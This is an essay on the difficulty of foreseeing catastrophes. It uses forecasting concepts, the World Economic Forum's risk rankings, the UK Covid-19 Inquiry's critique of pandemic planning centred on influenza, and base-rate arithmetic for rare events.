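# Hard-to-predict catastrophes and the difficulty of identifying the right ones in advance

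## What does it take to identify a catastrophe in advance?

A catastrophe is an event that kills, injures or ruins people on a scale beyond what ordinary emergency services can handle, such as a pandemic, great earthquake, major war or asteroid impact. Researchers also study catastrophes that have never occurred, including human extinction. A hazard is a kind of event that could cause such harm, for example an influenza pandemic. Anyone can list dozens of hazards. It is much harder to identify a catastrophe in advance, which means working out, early enough to act, which hazard will strike and in roughly what form.

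"Seeing a disaster coming" can refer to four different tasks. Naming a hazard means recognising that it could happen. Estimating it means giving it a probability over a stated period. Ranking it means comparing it with other hazards, usually by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do, so that a government or company knows where to spend first. Identifying it means picking it out as the one that will actually strike while there is still time to act.

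Known hazards are already well catalogued. *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025), a reference work from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers 281 hazards in eight types. More than 330 experts contributed to it, according to IRDR's *UNDRR and ISC Launch Updated Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025), and the entries range from floods and wildfires to pandemics and cyber threats. A government with all these profiles would still have to decide which hazards to prioritize in its next budget.

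Even when we know the probability of every possible outcome, we may be unable to identify in advance which one will occur. The management scholars Goodwin and Wright illustrate this with the British national lottery in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*. A draw could produce any of 13,983,816 sets of numbers, and the exact probability of each is known, but nobody can say which set will come up. Seismologists are in a similar position, with less exact odds. An earthquake prediction has to state the date and time, the place and the magnitude, and according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. USGS scientists calculate only the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a certain number of years.

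Such probabilities are still useful. Goodwin and Wright argue that a reliable estimate for an earthquake in a particular county lets people commit a sensible amount of money to it, even if the probability is very low. Deciding how much to spend is harder when the same money has to cover many hazards. A hazard with a one-in-ten chance each year of killing 10,000 people and a hazard with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million both amount to 1,000 expected deaths a year, so a modest error in any of the four numbers determines which ranks first.

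### Fifty hazards

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the tasks can lie. Imagine fifty hazards, each with a 0.5% chance of striking in any year, and suppose they are independent, so that one striking does not change the odds of the others. A given hazard stays quiet for a year with probability 0.995 and for ten years with probability 0.995^10, which is about 95.1%. The chance that it strikes at least once in the decade is therefore about 5%. For all fifty to stay quiet, 500 hazard-years must pass without an event:

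0.995^500 ≈ 0.08

The chance that at least one of the fifty catastrophes strikes within ten years is about 92%, but the list gives no reason to prepare for one over another.

If the planner has enough money to prepare for five of them, the chance that at least one of those five strikes during the decade is about 22%, but the chance that the first disaster to strike is one of the five is just 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the first disaster is one that the planner had named and estimated exactly right but had no money to prepare for.

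Better information about particular hazards would help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose new evidence raises the estimated probability of one hazard from 0.5% to 5% a year. That hazard would then have a 40% chance of striking within a decade and would belong at the top of the ranking, but roughly five times in six, one of the other 49 would still strike first.

Real hazards vary in likelihood and can affect one another. Wars spread disease, for example. Hazards that tend to strike together make a quiet decade more likely and a bad decade worse. But some catastrophe can still be likely when each particular one is unlikely, as with major earthquakes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In September 2026 the USGS estimated a 74.1% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the region within thirty years, as Quarnstrom (2026) reported in *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the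 Probability of a Quake*. For the Hayward and Rodgers Creek fault system, the most likely single source, the chance was 34.3%, according to White (2026), in *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing*. For the San Andreas fault, it was 25.5%. The seismologist Lucy Jones told White that the earthquake could come tomorrow or in another hundred years.

### The working vocabulary

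The base rate of an event is how often events of that kind have happened, per year or per case. Parkfield, a small Californian town on the San Andreas fault, had six moderate earthquakes from 1857 to 1966, an average of 22 years apart, which is a base rate of about 4.5% a year.

Parkfield also illustrates model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the theory behind an estimate is right, rather than about the numbers put into it. In 1985 Bakun and Lindh of the USGS predicted with 95% confidence that the next earthquake there would come between 1985 and 1993. If earthquakes came at random at the base rate of 4.5% a year, the chance of one in a nine-year window would be only about 34%. The rest of the confidence came from a model, described in the USGS history of the experiment, in which similar earthquakes break the same stretch of fault at nearly regular intervals. *The earthquake prediction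 experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994) described the 95% figure as seemingly over-simplified. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than ten years after the window closed.

To estimate a base rate, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar. Goodwin and Wright note that the yearly number of terrorist attacks of any kind worldwide is more predictable than the weekly number of terrorist kidnappings, because the wider class holds more cases. But a wide class is of very little use to an embassy guard who needs to know about next week. People also neglect useful reference classes. In a survey of entrepreneurs that Goodwin and Wright cite, more than 80% put their own chance of success at 70% or better, while the survival rate for new businesses can be as low as 33%.

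A distribution of event sizes has a heavy tail when a few extreme events account for much of the total harm. The textbook section *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark cannot usually attack many people at once, so even the worst attack adds little to the total. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a handful of fires may do most of the damage, and a best guess at the size of the next one could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The risk analyst and essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2020) puts pandemics in the heaviest-tailed class. Heavy tails make catastrophes hard to rank because most of the harm comes from events that barely appear in the record.

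Forecasts can also be judged on their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on 10% of the days for which a forecaster said 10%, those forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose it rains on ten days out of a hundred. A forecaster who says 10% every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Another forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but he can discriminate. He says 50% on twenty days, which include all ten wet ones, and 0% on the other eighty.

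Like the first forecaster, the planner who puts 0.5% on each of the fifty hazards is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and identifying a catastrophe in advance requires discrimination. For catastrophes, discrimination is also harder to demonstrate than calibration, because so few happen that a forecaster has little chance to show it.

### Events that recur, events that never have, and events nobody has named

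How far this vocabulary applies depends on the kind of event. Earthquakes and epidemics recur. de Neufville, a professional forecaster who used to work at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, calls wars, famines, pandemics and natural disasters "relatively predictable", since history shows roughly how often they occur in different circumstances. That is fair for their frequency but less so for their size, which is heavy-tailed, and it does not mean that a single event can be predicted. Taleb says an event can have stable, well-known properties and still not lend itself to prediction.

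Other events, including the most severe catastrophes, have never happened, so past event data cannot supply their probability, as Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* observes. People still estimate it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 probability claims covering 13 kinds of existential hazard, meaning hazards that might end humanity or bring down civilisation. One common method breaks the unprecedented event into a chain of steps that do have precedents and multiplies their probabilities together. Two teams used the same simple model of this sort to estimate the risk that laboratory research on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, which could place the same hazard at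 either the top or the bottom of a ranking.

There are also events that nobody has thought of. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002, and Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) begin their account of uncertainty from his distinction between known and unknown unknowns. The economist Kay (2020), in *Coronavirus*, treats unknown unknowns as the opposite of true randomness. In a lottery, every outcome and its probability are known, whereas nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has described. A partial exception is an unidentified hazard of a familiar type. In 2014 the USGS gave the Bay Area a 72% chance of a major earthquake, and *Map of known active faults in the San Francisco Bay region* (Aagaard, 2014) states that this figure included faults that nobody had yet discovered.

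Whether a catastrophe has a precedent can depend on how specifically it is described. Pandemics recur, but in 2019 a pandemic of a new coronavirus had no close precedent. A country such as Britain, which had planned chiefly for influenza, could correctly expect a pandemic and still be unprepared for one caused by a new coronavirus.

### Black swans

Unforeseen catastrophes are popularly called "black swans". Europeans believed all swans were white until they reached Australia and saw black ones. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) gives the term three conditions. The event lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable.

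The first condition refers to somebody's expectations, so whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. In a footnote to a later edition of the *Prologue*, Taleb writes that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but certainly not for the perpetrators. Not every shock is a black swan. According to Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020), he complained that people were misusing the term for Covid-19, which he called a white swan. Pandemics recur, and health experts had published warnings for years, as The Conversation's *Coronavirus is significant, but is it a true black swan event* points out.

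Risk analysts disagree about how much the term "black swan" should cover. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, applies it to any extreme event that is surprising relative to one's knowledge, and distinguishes events unknown to everyone, events that others knew about, and events that people had considered and dismissed as too improbable. Haugen and Vinnem (2015) want to reserve the term for unknown unknowns, because they think the wider usage leads to bad risk management. They have a point, since Aven's three types are different failures that need different remedies. In the first, nobody had identified the hazard. In the second, somebody had, but the knowledge never reached the people who needed it. In the third, people knew of the hazard but underestimated its probability, and somebody could have checked their estimate.

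When a hazard involves a human adversary, identifying it in advance can prevent the event that would have proved the warning right. Taleb argues that if people had taken the September 11 plot seriously the day before, there would have been fighter planes overhead and locked cockpit doors, and the attack would not have taken place. He imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit those doors just in time. Nothing happens, the airlines resent the cost, and the legislator retires thinking himself a failure.

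### An old and general difficulty

Goodwin and Wright wrote their review in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, but the evidence in it goes back to a 1923 study of expert maize judges, whose judgements turned out to be poorly calibrated. They trace bad probabilities for rare, high-impact events to six causes:

- the reference class holds too few cases;
- the class is out of date or contains no extreme events;
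- the statistical model is wrong for the data;
- forecasters mistake correlation for cause;
- cognitive biases distort judgement, for instance when vivid events seem likelier than they are;
- forecasters look at the problem through a single habitual frame and miss what lies outside it.

Each of the eight methods has a serious weakness when checked against the six causes. Statistical forecasting needs data that rare events do not provide. Experts can forecast very well where feedback is quick and plentiful, as with the weather, but a specialist in major nuclear accidents may never get any. The Delphi method, in which a panel revises its forecasts over several anonymous rounds, beat simple averaging of individual judgements in twelve of sixteen comparisons, but these were not specifically about catastrophes. A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs,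 can price an event only after somebody has thought of it and written the contract.

Scenario planning asks managers to work through several plausible futures without estimating how likely each one is. The mortgage business of a large European bank held such an exercise months before the American market in subprime (high-risk) home loans collapsed. The directors raised nothing that could lead to the collapse, although the bank was considering lending more in the subprime market at the time.

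Goodwin and Wright admit that calibration on rare events is hard to measure, so much of their verdict rests on reasoning about what each method can and cannot correct, rather than on tests. Their standard is also lenient, because they ask only for well-calibrated probabilities. A method could meet that standard in full and still not help a planner with fifty hazards tell which one will occur. They suggest that an organisation can protect itself without a forecast, through spare capacity, flexibility and insurance, or can build dissent into its planning by requiring somebody to attack the prevailing view. They also suggest using more extreme scenarios, but concede that even these may not contain the event that occurs.

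## Have official lists of risks contained the disasters that followed?

Some official rankings of hazards are now old enough to compare with what happened. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, has published a Global Risks Report since 2006. The British government has ranked civil emergencies since 2005, and a public inquiry has examined its files on pandemics. Both lists included pandemics long before Covid-19. By 2020, however, infectious disease had fallen well down the Forum's ranking. British officials still ranked pandemics at the top, but they had planned for an influenza pandemic.

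### The Global Risks Reports

The World Economic Forum ranks risks by surveying people in business, government, universities and civil society. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on 1,302 responses from August and September 2025. Respondents first picked, from a list of 33 risks, the one they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and the Forum ranked the risks by number of votes. They then scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum averaged the scores. They could also name a risk they thought was missing.

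These rankings measure concern, not probability. "Geoeconomic confrontation", meaning the use of sanctions, capital restrictions and supply chains as weapons, came top for 2026 with 18% of the votes, but that does not mean it had an 18% chance of causing a crisis. If every respondent thought that one risk had a 30% chance of causing a crisis and another had a 29% chance, the first would get all the votes. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) did rate likelihood, but on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and a 3 cannot be checked against events. The rankings therefore cannot be well or badly calibrated, but we can still check roughly whether respondents ranked the risks that materialised above those that did not.

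The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* reviews twenty years of its rankings. Terrorism and avian influenza were prominent worries in the first edition, published in 2006. Its technology risks were nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields, "pervasive computing" (computers built into everyday surroundings) and the convergence of different technologies. By 2025, misinformation, surveillance, cyber warfare and AI had replaced these. Pervasive computing has some connection with what followed, but a company guided by the 2006 list would have put much of its effort into hazards that have since dropped off it.

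The World Economic Forum did better on finance, at least at first. Its chart of past rankings lists a blow-up in asset prices among the top five risks by impact for 2007, and that edition came out some months before the financial crisis began. Respondents kept asset bubbles near the top of the long-term ranking during and just after the crisis, then moved them sharply down as the economy recovered. By 2026 they ranked them 27th of 33 risks over a ten-year horizon.

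Respondents were slower to worry about war. The *Global Risks Report* published in January 2023, almost a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, ranked the cost-of-living crisis as the top risk over two years (World Economic Forum, *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years*, 2026). Respondents had overlooked state-based armed conflict (war involving at least one state) as a leading risk for that period, according to the *Global Risks Report 2025* (Elsner, Atkinson and Zahidi, 2025). For 2025, 23% of respondents chose it as the most likely cause of a global crisis, more than chose any other risk.

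Geoeconomic confrontation has moved just as quickly, from 14th on the two-year list in 2024 to ninth in 2025 and first in 2026, after a year of upheaval in trade policy. Armed conflict came second in the vote for 2026. On the ten-year list, however, the World Economic Forum's respondents put extreme weather first and geoeconomic confrontation 19th.

Infectious disease has risen and fallen in the same way. Pandemics were among the top five risks by impact in 2007 and 2008, according to *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* (2020), an article from GARP, an association of risk managers. In the decade before Covid-19, infectious disease made the top five only once, in 2015, straight after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when it ranked second by impact. A year later it was no longer among the top risks, according to the World Economic Forum's *COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our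 blind spots to risk* (2020). The Forum's *Global Risks 2018* (2018) and *The Global Risks Report 2019* (2019) both ranked it tenth by impact.

The 2020 edition appeared in January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in Wuhan. It again ranked infectious disease tenth by impact and left it out of the ten likeliest risks. A year later infectious disease ranked first, according to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021). By 2026 it had fallen back to 27th of 33 risks in the two-year outlook. Business leaders changed their minds even faster. In a separate Forum survey of 13,000 of them, infectious disease rose 28 places to second in 2020, according to Giger's *COVID-19 could distract the world from even greater threats* (2020).

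The World Economic Forum explained the rankings in March 2020 by saying that people feel most threatened by what is closest to them, even when asked about the next ten years. For some risks this is reasonable, since a war already under way makes a wider war more likely. But the end of the Ebola epidemic did not make the next pandemic less likely, so the fall in the ranking from 2015 to 2016 can only reflect a change in what respondents were thinking about. Anyone who used the rankings to decide what to prepare for would have bought most of their pandemic supplies just after an epidemic and let them run down before the next one.

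### Influenza at the top of the British list

The British government's assessments were more ambitious than the Forum's, because officials estimated both the likelihood of each hazard and the harm it would do. They kept the full assessment secret and from 2008 published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The fullest account of how they handled pandemics comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which could legally compel people to provide documents and sworn testimony. Its *Module 1 report* (Baroness Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

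Pandemic influenza was the most significant civil emergency risk in every British assessment from 2005 until just before Covid-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him in his first-day briefing that it was the government's highest risk. They put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any given year, based on only three pandemics in the twentieth century. Their "reasonable worst case" was 750,000 deaths.

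A reasonable worst-case scenario is the challenging but plausible version of a hazard that a government plans against. British officials grouped related risks and wrote one such scenario for each group, rather than trying to describe every possible emergency. Each scenario had to meet a minimum likelihood, which in 2019 was a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years. It also had to represent the consequences of the whole group well enough for planners to work from it.

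For infectious disease among humans, they wrote one scenario for an influenza pandemic and another for an outbreak of some other emerging disease, severe for those who caught it but limited in scale. "Casualties" here means people harmed but not killed.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other disease: deaths | Other disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
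| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 assessment, influenza could kill 4,100 times as many people as any other new disease. More than 200,000 UK death certificates have since mentioned Covid-19, which is about a quarter of the assessment's figure for influenza and over a thousand times its figure for other new diseases. Officials had a scenario for a huge influenza outbreak, but their scenario for other new diseases covered only a small one.

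The figure of 200 came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed fewer than 800 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Officials based the scenarios on advice given in February 2013 by the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert committee of the Department of Health. The committee called an outbreak of a new disease "likely" and "probable", but warned that nobody could yet say anything more about its likelihood or impact. The department nevertheless took SARS as the sole basis for the scenario. Hallett calls this a significant error, because it implied that a new disease other than influenza would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic. The distribution of pandemic sizes is also so heavy-tailed that a single contained outbreak is weak evidence of how bad the next one could be.

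The two death figures also rested on opposite assumptions about the response. For influenza, officials left out the effect of any countermeasures, reasoning that it would depend on the nature of the virus. For other diseases, they assumed in the 2019 assessment that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Part of the gap between the figures therefore came from these assumptions rather than from the viruses. Hallett notes that the assessments did not always state or explain which countermeasures were assumed, so a minister comparing the figures could easily have missed the difference.

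Officials used influenza as the model for every pandemic because they assumed it was representative enough. If so, a country ready for 820,000 influenza deaths would have most of what it needed for any smaller pandemic. But diseases differ in how they spread and in what stops them, and officials planning for mass influenza gave little thought to large-scale testing, contact tracing or quarantine. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had already reported unease that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction.

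From 2008 to 2019 the assessments also stated repeatedly that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS that would be the basis for dealing with future outbreaks. The Inquiry asked the government for that plan and never received one. It obtained only interim plans written by individual health agencies, one for SARS in 2003 and one for MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2014. Hallett is not satisfied that a UK-wide plan ever existed.

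### Flaws that went beyond the choice of virus

Hallett found five flaws in British risk assessment, the first of which was reliance on a single scenario. The other four would have hurt the country in an influenza pandemic too.

Planners had concentrated on coping with a pandemic and had hardly considered stopping one. They treated mass illness and death as inevitable, which Hancock described to the Inquiry as a failure of "doctrine". Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed. He thought that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was also sensible to have a plan in case that failed. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had written to the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the risk assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies, but that how effectively they used it to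 prevent emergencies varied. He made the same point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014.

Officials also assessed emergencies one at a time, although one emergency can set off another and the response can also cause harm. Sir Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, wrote in July 2019 that the method did not capture these connections well enough. The head of the unit responsible agreed this was worth exploring, but the pandemic began within months. As a result, nobody had examined the side effects of a lockdown in advance. In April 2022 a government board noted that lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020, the largest on record.

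The assessments also included little on long-term weaknesses in the population. They accounted for age and existing medical conditions but largely left out poverty and other social causes of vulnerability. Britain entered 2020 with high levels of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, and with health services already close to capacity.

Finally, the assessment was too loosely connected to what the country could do. Hallett recommends that planners identify a risk and build the capabilities to meet it, and that they also start from existing capabilities and work out how large the risk is. A pandemic will do less harm to a country that can test, trace and isolate on a large scale, so having that capability should change where a pandemic ranks.

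These findings imply that identifying the right disease in advance would have had limited benefit. If officials had put "coronavirus" at the top of the list in 2019 and changed nothing else, they would still have had a plan that assumed mass infection, no assessment of how a lockdown would affect the economy, and no testing system that could grow quickly. The largest gaps were in measures that help against many diseases.

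### Was Covid-19 foreseeable?

British officials had a reasonable defence on several points. Influenza was the greatest pandemic risk, and Hallett says it still is. Experts throughout the Western world had advised the same. Hallett also accepts that it was rational to include both an influenza pandemic and a smaller outbreak like SARS, provided this did not exclude other possibilities.

Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, from 2016 to 2020. She told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything that might happen. The system relied on identifying useful capabilities and adapting them quickly, and her unit "did not realistically have the capacity" for many pandemic scenarios. This is a good argument against writing dozens of scenarios, but a less convincing response to Hallett's main complaint. One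 more scenario, in which a new pathogen reaches pandemic scale, would have met that complaint, and officials could have written it without guessing which virus was coming.

Some witnesses and government departments described Covid-19 as a black swan. David Alexander and Bruce Mann, expert witnesses on risk management, told the Inquiry that most civil emergencies are foreseeable in some form. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, said that foreknowledge is never complete and that surprises will occur whatever governments do. Hallett concluded that Covid-19 was not a black swan, because the recent experience of SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, including one on a pandemic scale.

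Nobody could have foreseen the particular virus, but officials could have imagined a pandemic of something other than influenza just by combining two hazards they had already recorded. Governments plan at that level of detail, so Hallett's argument is the stronger one.

She did, however, reach her verdict knowing what had happened, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this tendency, called hindsight bias, in an experiment published in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then judged from the account how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group learned nothing about the result. The other four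 groups each read an extra sentence saying that one of the outcomes had occurred, with a different outcome for each group.

Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. Reading a false ending had a similar effect, so the students cannot simply have been recognising the truth. In a follow-up experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave inflated figures.

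Risk lists are especially likely to set off this bias because, after a disaster, people look for the matching entry and pay little attention to the others. With 33 categories as broad as "infectious diseases", almost any global disaster will match one. When the World Economic Forum released its 2021 report, it pointed out that it had been highlighting the risk of a global pandemic since 2006 (*The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks*, 2021). It had, but its January 2020 edition ranked nine risks above infectious disease by impact and at least ten above it by likelihood.

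State-based armed conflict rose from 24th to seventh on the World Economic Forum's ten-year risk list between 2010 and 2011. In its look back over twenty years, the Forum suggests that this was perhaps partly because the Syrian civil war began in March 2011, but the 2011 edition had come out in January.

Relying on what people wrote before the event gives some protection against hindsight, and Hallett has a good deal of such evidence, including Hine's report from 2010, the pathogens committee's warning from 2013 and Vallance's letter from July 2019. But the Inquiry's staff selected its evidence from a very large number of documents, already knowing what kind of failure they were looking for. The passages Hallett quotes from Walport and Vallance are strong evidence that the British method had known weaknesses, but they deal with prevention and connections between risks, and neither mentions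 a coronavirus. The case that officials should have expected a coronavirus pandemic rests mainly on SARS and MERS. Hindsight is not much of a problem for that case, since anyone could have made the same argument in 2013.

### Changes to British risk assessment

The first outside review of the British method came after the pandemic had begun. In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering, a professional body, to examine the 2019 assessment. The Academy reported that September and made 13 recommendations, according to its *Academy comments on government response to COVID inquiry module*. The Academy advised officials to write a range of scenarios for each risk and to study how risks are connected.

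It also advised officials not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, because they cannot assess it with much confidence across all risks. It recommended giving more weight to an emergency's impact and the country's preparedness for it. Hallett agrees, as did Letwin, Walport and Vallance in their evidence. This is a large departure from the usual method of multiplying probability by harm. It would stop a badly estimated probability from pushing a devastating hazard to the bottom of the list.

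If officials ignored likelihood altogether, though, a large asteroid impact would rank above influenza every year. The Academy did not go that far, but officials who give likelihood less weight still have to decide how much less. Officials left a coronavirus pandemic out of the 2019 assessment because they had grouped every pandemic under influenza, and probably not because they considered one too unlikely. The threshold for inclusion was 1 in 100,000, and after SARS and MERS few experts would have put the chance below that.

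The 2022 assessment included more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases. Hallett welcomed them in 2024 but thought the work was unfinished, and she found no reference in the assessment to interconnected risks. Her report recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios towards a wider range. On 16 January 2025 a minister told Parliament that the government accepted her call for a better approach to risk assessment and was publishing an updated National Risk Register (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In its formal response, the government said it had strengthened the national assessment and brought in more outside challenge.

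The UK government's (2025) update on the Inquiry's recommendations listed two further documents from July 2025, a separate analysis of chronic risks and a Resilience Action Plan. By March 2026, in its response to the Inquiry's second report, the government was also describing a "Concept of Operations" for each risk that could engage the whole of government. Each Concept of Operations sets out which bodies would meet in an emergency and how they would make decisions.

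Ministers kept the reasonable worst case, and still consider a single plausible and challenging scenario the right benchmark for developing the government's generic response. But they agreed that planning should not depend on one such scenario in isolation, and promised to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. Lord Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, had told the Inquiry in 2023 that this kind of scenario contributed to the slow response in early 2020. He thought the government had focused too much on whether the reasonable worst case would occur and too little on what was likely to happen.

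## How much can past frequencies tell us?

British officials put the risk of a pandemic at 3% a year because three influenza pandemics began in the twentieth century, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. But the same underlying risk could easily have produced one pandemic or five, so three events are compatible with a wide range of rates.

We can calculate how wide the interval is by assuming that pandemics arrive at random, independently and at a constant average rate. The number in a century then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events. The exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.6% a year, at which three or more pandemics would occur in only 2.5% of centuries, to 8.8% a year, at which three or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. That is a range from one pandemic about every 160 years to one about every 11. The chance of at least one in the next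 decade is 6% at the bottom of the interval, 26% at the officials' figure and 58% at the top.

More events would narrow the interval only slowly. Thirty pandemics in a thousand years would also give an average rate of 3% a year, but the interval would still run from 2.0% to 4.3%.

### When nothing has happened yet

For some hazards, the count is zero. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, slightly more than 80 years ago. Dividing zero uses by that period gives a base rate of zero, which Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, calls rarely sensible. Beck coordinates forecasting at Metaculus, a website where people publish and score predictions.

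A quiet run does put a ceiling on the risk. If the chance of nuclear use is p in any year, and one year does not affect the next, the chance of 80 quiet years is (1 − p)^80. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

If the annual risk were above about 3.7%, a run of 80 years without a catastrophe would happen less than one time in twenty. The record sets no lower limit on the risk, because a risk of zero fits those 80 years best.

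To get a single estimate, a planner has to add a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to the possible rates before looking at the record. The French mathematician Laplace treated every annual chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s events in n years, his rule puts the chance of an event next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no events in 80 years, that is 1/82, or about 1.2%. The twentieth-century statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight near 0 and 1, which gives (s + ½)/(n + 1), or about 0.6% for the same record.

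| Record | Simple frequency | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in 80 years | 0% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 in 100 years | 3.0% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 30 in 1,000 years | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.0% |

The choice of prior hardly matters when there are thirty past events, but it can double or halve the estimate when there are none. For example, the estimated chance of nuclear use within the next decade is 11% under Laplace's prior and 6% under Jeffreys's, and neither formula includes any information about weapons or politics.

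Somebody who does know about those things may start with a very different estimate of the risk, and 80 quiet years will change it little. Such a run has a 45% chance of occurring if the annual risk is 1 in 100 and a 99% chance if it is 1 in 10,000, so the record favours the lower figure by only about 2.2 to 1. It barely distinguishes 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, since the chances are then 92% and 99%.

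### Choosing what to count

The base rates so far depend on which events we count. Adding the 2009 swine flu pandemic and Covid-19 brings the total since 1900 to five pandemics, or 4% a year. Counting only those as deadly as the 1918 pandemic leaves one, or 0.8% a year. All of these are correct base rates for a pandemic, but they differ by up to a factor of five because they use different reference classes.

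Beck traces the problem to the logician John Venn, who pointed out in 1876 that any event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Venn advised "the more special the series the better", until the class is too narrow to contain enough cases. A forecaster can also calculate the rates for several classes and combine them. Doing so at least shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of class, though the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

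Some base rates are also less informative than others. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it. If North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the past fifty years (Beck's hypothetical figure), the chance of a test next year would not be 5% in the same sense, because a government decides when to test and has reasons for its decision. Wars and terrorist attacks also depend on such decisions.

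Even so, people do worse when they ignore base rates. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read personality sketches of people supposedly drawn from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or from a group with the numbers reversed. Without a sketch, they could state the odds that a person drawn at random was an engineer. With one, they judged mostly by how much the person sounded like an engineer and took little notice of the group's makeup. A vivid account of how a disaster might unfold can likewise lead people to overlook how often such disasters happen.

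### Gaps in the record and changes in the world

Counting is also difficult when the list of past events is incomplete. Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour contain 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. That is a base rate of about 2% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.1% to 3.8%. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics. A looser definition gives 51 events, or about one a decade.

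The number of recorded catastrophes in every category jumps in the 1500s and again around 1900. Famines should have become rarer as farming and storage improved, so a rise in recorded famines suggests the earlier lists are incomplete. Historians know less about a famine in the 1400s than about one in the 1920s, especially outside Europe, and many death tolls are guesswork. If the lists miss events, the true rate was higher than the recorded one.

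The interval is also too narrow, because catastrophes are not independent. Famine had weakened Europeans before the Black Death arrived, and political turmoil has set off many famines and epidemics. Events that trigger one another come in clusters, and eleven clustered events provide less information than eleven independent ones. The lists also count the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China twice, as a war and as a famine.

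A complete record could still mislead if the process behind it has changed. Statistical tests on the count show no clear trend between 1500 and 1900. The century from 1850 to 1950 looks unusually bad, though that may be due to better records, and the decades since about 1960 look unusually calm. Better food production probably explains the decline in famines and will probably last. The decline in large wars may owe more to American dominance after 1945, which might not last. Whether to extrapolate from five centuries or from the last six decades therefore depends on a theory of why things became calmer, which we can't get from the count alone.

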